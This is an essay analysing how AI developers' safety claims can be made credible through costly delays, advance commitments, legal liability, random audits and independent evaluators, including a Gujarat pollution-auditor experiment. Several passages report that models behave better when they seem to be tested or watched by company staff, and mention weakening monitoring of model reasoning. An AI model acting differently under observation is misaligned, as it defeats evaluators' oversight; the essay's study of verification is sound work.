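On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

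Delaying a release can show how much a developer cares about safety. Suppose the delay costs 10 in lost business and earns trust worth 5 to any developer. A careful developer also values the reduction in risk at 6, while a careless one values it at nothing. The delay is then worth 11 to the careful developer and 5 to the careless one, so only the careful one delays. But if the audience rewarded the delay with trust worth 12, the careless developer would delay too, and the delay would no longer show which developer was careful.

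Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. So nobody can tell how much of the rise was a reward for the delay.

The blog's stronger objection is that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original start date and will not see training begin. They also cannot check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. A company that invented such a delay would face no consequences unless someone exposed it. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

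Outsiders can more easily observe a delayed release. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. A careless company would be reluctant to do the same, although one that lacked the computing power to serve a new model could present the shortage as caution.

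In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is sometimes true. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concludes from the prospectus that the company was playing down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If a company gives investors and the public different accounts of the same sacrifice, at least one group should discount what it hears.

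### Promising in advance

A developer that names its tests and thresholds before it has results gives up some freedom to choose among them afterwards. If it has promised to publish all ten runs of a benchmark, it cannot quietly publish only the best. But making the promise requires no sacrifice, so a strategic developer can make the same one while planning to break it.

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. The safeguards would cost 20, and the developer would lose 100 if people learned that it had broken the promise. A strategic developer keeps the promise only if the chance of discovery is at least 20%. Unlike a promise to take "appropriate" precautions, a promise to publish a named test on a named date easily meets this condition, because everyone can see when the developer misses the date.

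OpenAI's own account suggests that a threshold set in advance affected its work on Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI another reason to act, so the threshold does not fully explain these steps.

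On November 30, by contrast, OpenAI called on every leading developer to commit to keeping humans in control. The call set no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement, according to Tech Trenches. Nobody could catch a company breaking such a commitment until it was too late. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

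### Opening the records and letting staff speak

Releasing transcripts and test code satisfies Spence's condition better than most practices. Suppose the release costs an honest developer 1 in staff time. A developer that has misreported its results spends the same 1 and also faces a 40% chance that readers will find the discrepancy, which would cost it 50, so its expected cost is 21. If being believed is worth 10, only the honest developer will release its records.

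A dishonest developer could still release only flattering transcripts, so the signal is much stronger if the developer releases all of them or lets readers choose a random sample. Security can justify keeping some tests private, but Reuel and colleagues found that developers often omit even the settings needed to repeat a benchmark.

A developer can also make its word more credible by letting staff speak out, because doing so is riskier when they know something damaging. But a company can easily adopt a written policy against retaliation and then find other reasons to dismiss people. Giving up the legal right to silence former staff is more convincing because it is hard to reverse. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses only after a journalist had exposed them, so that decision revealed little about its motives.

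Employees' public statements are better evidence than a policy. According to Transformer, the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said publicly that he was "deeply worried" about the declining usefulness of monitoring models' reasoning. If employees can make such criticisms and keep their jobs, their silence on other matters is slightly more reassuring, but only slightly, because many of them own shares or fear for their careers.

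### Making false statements expensive

Legal liability gives a developer more to lose if it is caught lying. In the basic example of repeated reporting, a developer with a 5% chance of discovery stays honest only if a lie would gain it no more than 4.5. A legal penalty of 100 on discovery raises that limit by 5, to 9.5. The penalty would not raise the limit if nobody could discover the lie.

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in 2025, as the newsletter *AI #136* reported. Since January 2026, the law has forbidden their developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, or roughly $1 million every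 eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, though an official finding that it had lied might.

The future of SB 53 is uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would have replaced state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Critics said the bill would override parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's policy leads said the company would revise that language.

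Securities law can impose much larger losses, because investors may sue over false statements that affected a share's price. Anthropic became subject to more of these rules when it listed its shares in November 2026. It admitted in its prospectus that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the prospectus's 261-page main body, compared with 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

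But warnings in a prospectus are weak signals of honesty. They protect the company if something goes wrong, so a dishonest company has as much reason as an honest one to list every risk its lawyers can identify. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Securities law also protects investors, while many of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares.

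State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection law if a company deceives its customers about a product. They could use such a case to punish a false safety claim even if no investor had lost money.

Customers who leave because they no longer believe a developer impose a reputational penalty, whereas a court order to pay is outside enforcement and does not depend on what customers believe. The two can reinforce each other. Lawyers can demand internal documents, which makes dishonesty more likely to be discovered, and a judgment gives customers evidence they could not have gathered themselves.

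A developer could repeat the main claims from its system card in its contracts and promise compensation if they prove false. Suppose it promises to pay 50, and later evidence refutes 5% of honest reports and 50% of dishonest ones. The guarantee costs an honest developer 2.5 on average and a dishonest one 25, so if being believed is worth 10, only the honest one gains by offering it. This could work for claims about a model's programming ability or the security of customers' data. A guarantee against catastrophe would be worth much less, because the damage could far exceed everything the company owns.

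## How much does outside checking add to reputation?

Penalties, guarantees and advance promises deter a false report only if somebody might discover it. An outside auditor can raise that chance directly.

### Adding an audit to the basic condition

In the basic example of repeated reporting, a developer whose lie is exposed loses trust worth 10 per period, which has a present value of 90, so a 5% chance of discovery deters only lies worth up to 4.5. Suppose an auditor picks one report in ten at random, always recognises a false one and publishes the finding. A lie then goes undiscovered only if the auditor doesn't pick that report and nobody else discovers the lie, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance of discovery is therefore 14.5%, which deters lies worth up to 0.145 × 90, or about 13.

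| Share of reports audited | Chance that a lie comes out | Largest gain the developer will resist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 13 |
| 25% | 29% | 26 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47 |
| 100% | 100% | 90 |

Rare checks can be enough to deter lying when the developer has far more trust to lose than a single lie would gain. If trust were worth 100 per period, auditing one report in ten would deter any lie worth up to 130. If trust were worth only 1, the same audits would deter only lies worth up to 1.3. Large gains also make lying harder to deter. In the earlier race example, a false report added 50 to what the developer could gain, and the auditor would have to check more than half of all reports to deter it. Even certain exposure afterwards would not deter a lie worth more than 90.

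A check before anyone relies on the report does better, because a developer caught at that stage gains nothing from the lie. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, analyse this kind of check. A sender gains V if the receiver accepts a bad proposal, and loses L if an audit exposes the false explanation that came with it. If p is the chance of exposure, their payoffs imply that lying doesn't pay when

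p × (V + L) ≥ V + (cost of a true explanation) − (cost of a false one)

(The paper prints the two costs in the opposite order, which appears to be a mistake, since a lie that costs more to prepare should be less tempting.) If the costs are equal, p must be at least V ÷ (V + L). For a developer with 90 to lose, a 53% chance of exposure before release would deter a lie worth 100. No audit after release could deter that lie.

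Bańka and Chudziak also ran an experiment in which one AI agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them. The approving agent accepted over 96% of borderline proposals that were within the rules when the trader attached specific, checkable claims, and at most 9% when it didn't. The experiment is much weaker evidence that audits deter lying. In two settings the approving agent audited 30% of proposals, but the condition required at least a 33% chance of exposure in one and 67% in the other. Lying should have been worthwhile in both, yet fewer than 1% of the approved proposals broke the rules. The figure was also below 1% without audits, so the trader may have had little inclination to cheat.

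### Choosing claims by lottery

A system card can contain hundreds of claims, and checking them all would be slow and expensive. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that outsiders verify a fixed fraction of important safety claims, chosen by lottery. Authors would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that nobody could change the evidence unnoticed before the check. Navaie wrote the scheme for safety research in general, and nobody has tested it. Outside verification seems rare in that field. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its central claim.

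The lottery matters because a developer that knew which claims an auditor would check could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. Suppose a system card makes 200 claims and the auditor draws 20, with every claim equally likely to be chosen. A developer that falsified ten claims would have a 66% chance of being caught, but one that falsified a single claim would have only a 10% chance. This kind of lottery is therefore much better at catching widespread exaggeration than one crucial lie.

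The auditor can correct this by more often selecting the claims that developers are most tempted to lie about. With the numbers in the basic example, deterring a lie worth 4 requires no audit, deterring one worth 20 requires an 18% chance of an audit, and deterring one worth 60 requires a 65% chance. Navaie similarly suggests a higher chance of selection for claims that developers use to justify releasing a model. The auditor might then check every verdict that catastrophic risk is low, but check most programming scores only occasionally.

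### Tests that developers cannot see in advance

A benchmark score can be accurate and still overstate how capable a model is if the developer trained it for that benchmark. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies how an evaluator should design tests when developers know of important tasks that the evaluator hasn't thought of. A developer gains only by improving on the listed tasks if the evaluator publishes a fixed list. If the list is instead private and the evaluator draws a task from it at random, the developer does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks not on the list because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator knows.

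A score based on one task is very noisy, and using four times as many tasks roughly halves the typical error. But when the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, the developer learns what to expect next time. In the model, the upper limit on the resulting harm is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks per round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, the limit reaches 17% of its maximum after ten rounds of 8 tasks and 44% after ten rounds of 32.

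The evaluator can counter this by adding neglected tasks. In simulations based on a public benchmark, the harm then rose before falling. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and seldom updated them, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many benchmarks. For example, HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, gained only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

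Truong and colleagues study how broadly capable AI models become, and their model includes no false reports. Still, a private test conducted by an outsider also prevents a developer from choosing its best run or its favourite benchmark. CAISI tested models from DeepSeek and Z.ai this way, using its unpublished PortBench. However, Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the public cannot easily audit a private benchmark. Readers who distrust the developer therefore have to trust the evaluator.

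### Support or substitute?

In the basic example, an audit deters lying only because a developer caught lying loses its customers' trust. If that trust had no value to the developer, even certain detection would not deter lying unless a court or regulator added a penalty. Outside checking and reputation therefore depend on each other to deter lying, at least where the law is weak.

Audits also provide outcomes when ordinary use produces few. In the earlier example of a cautious liar, it took 25 years to accumulate fifty outcomes. An auditor who checked 20 claims about each model would provide more than that by the third model. Auditors can also examine models that the developer has withheld from customers.

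But other people may stop checking reports once they know that an auditor is doing so. Suppose customers and researchers would have discovered 15% of false reports by themselves, which gives a bound of 13.5. If a 10% audit makes them so complacent that they discover only 2%, the total chance of discovery falls to 11.8% and the bound to 10.6, so the audit makes lying more attractive. An auditor's approval may also increase the gain from an undetected lie, because customers rely more heavily on a report they think someone has checked, as many investors did with credit ratings before 2008.

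Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a receiver could let the audit rate fall towards zero as a sender builds a reputation for truthfulness. This would save money, but a strategic developer could tell the truth until audits became rare and then lie when the stakes were high, like the enemy in Sobel's model. In the basic example, deterring a lie worth 10 requires auditing at least 6% of reports however good the developer's record is, so a good record could reasonably lower the audit rate to 6% but no further.

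### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The audience has to trust an auditor's report too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, the auditors had a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with 473 factories, about half of which stayed under the old system.

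For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then visited a random sample of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the new system introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

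The old auditors also had reputations to protect, but the customers who hired them wanted passing results, so a reputation for strictness would have lost them business. An auditor's concern for its reputation therefore helps the public only if the public, or someone acting for it, chooses the auditor.

### How AI evaluators get their work

AI evaluators in late 2026 had some of the same problems as Gujarat's old auditors.

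| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The factory | Chance | Usually the developer |
| Who pays them | The factory | A central fund | It varies; some take no fee but depend on the developer for access |
| Who repeats their tests | Nobody routinely | Technical staff, at random | Nobody routinely |

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how little time outside evaluators can get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, and OpenAI agreed that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

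Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. The two companies did not mention this conflict in their press releases about the evaluation.

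Evaluators who work inside a developer can see more, but find it harder to stay detached. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors chiefly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise their new friends. Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators publish their findings, but will keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary details. Amodei has said that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it keeps to this.

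Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* argues that even generous access may not produce reliable results. The research group Transluce found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with employee-like access could see better behaviour than the public does.

Gujarat's remedies would partly carry over to AI evaluation. A central fund could pay evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would be harder, because only a few dozen organisations do this work and they specialise in different dangers. Re-checking also works best when there is a definite right answer, so a second team can confirm a score on a hacking test much more easily than a judgement that catastrophic risk is low.

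### What companies and governments have promised

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

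In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls are working, which is a different question from whether its system cards are true. The auditors report to the board committee, and if they reveal a false claim only to the board, that does not reduce public trust in the developer. Such a finding would therefore not raise p in the basic condition unless it got out.

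Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one that the government would oversee and the industry would fund, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The later plan relies more on the companies. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the body would support outside testing before release and set qualifications for auditors, and could start by early 2027. A common fund could make evaluators less dependent on the developers they evaluate. But if the developers controlled the body, they would jointly decide who was qualified to audit them.

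Australia announced in November that it would legally require the most advanced AI companies to allow independent evaluation, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation. In the United States, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators.

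Evaluators' findings may have little effect even when they are public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86%), the company had not publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share they ignored could be much lower. But customers cannot reward or punish companies for responses they never hear about. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

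Miranda Bogen of CDT says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants rules that require companies to fix what the testers find. Keeping reports honest is a narrower goal, and publishing the findings would help with it even without such rules, provided that customers or investors cared about the findings.

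### The case against compulsory checks

Checks cost money and, above all, delay releases. A developer that waits 20 business days for an evaluator may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Navaie accepts that this discourages companies from volunteering, but it is also a reason to make checks compulsory for all of them at once. Choosing what to check by lottery keeps the total cost down, and claims that would do little lasting harm if false can be checked after release. The cost would still burden small developers more, so it makes sense to limit compulsory checks to the most capable models.

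Security is a more serious objection, because every outsider who sees a dangerous model or the details of an attack could leak them. Navaie proposes showing sensitive material only to vetted checkers, and publishing a log of what the developer has withheld, why, and when it will reconsider. Some risk remains, but developers already trust many employees and some outside testers with such material, so a few vetted checkers should usually add little danger.

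The methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings of the test. Poor audits weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose an auditor checks every report but recognises only 30% of false ones and wrongly condemns 10% of honest ones. In the basic example the bound is then about 11, which is lower than the 13 from a perfect audit of one report in ten. Compulsory audits can also have little effect. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

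That methods for evaluating models are immature is a strong reason not to let auditors certify that a model is safe, but a weaker reason not to let them audit the developer's report. An auditor with access to the company's records and staff can find out whether it ran the tests it described, how many times it ran them, which results it left out and whether the published figures match the originals. None of this requires a reliable way to measure catastrophic risk. The developer could still make an honest mistake about that risk, but it would find it much harder to misstate the evidence.
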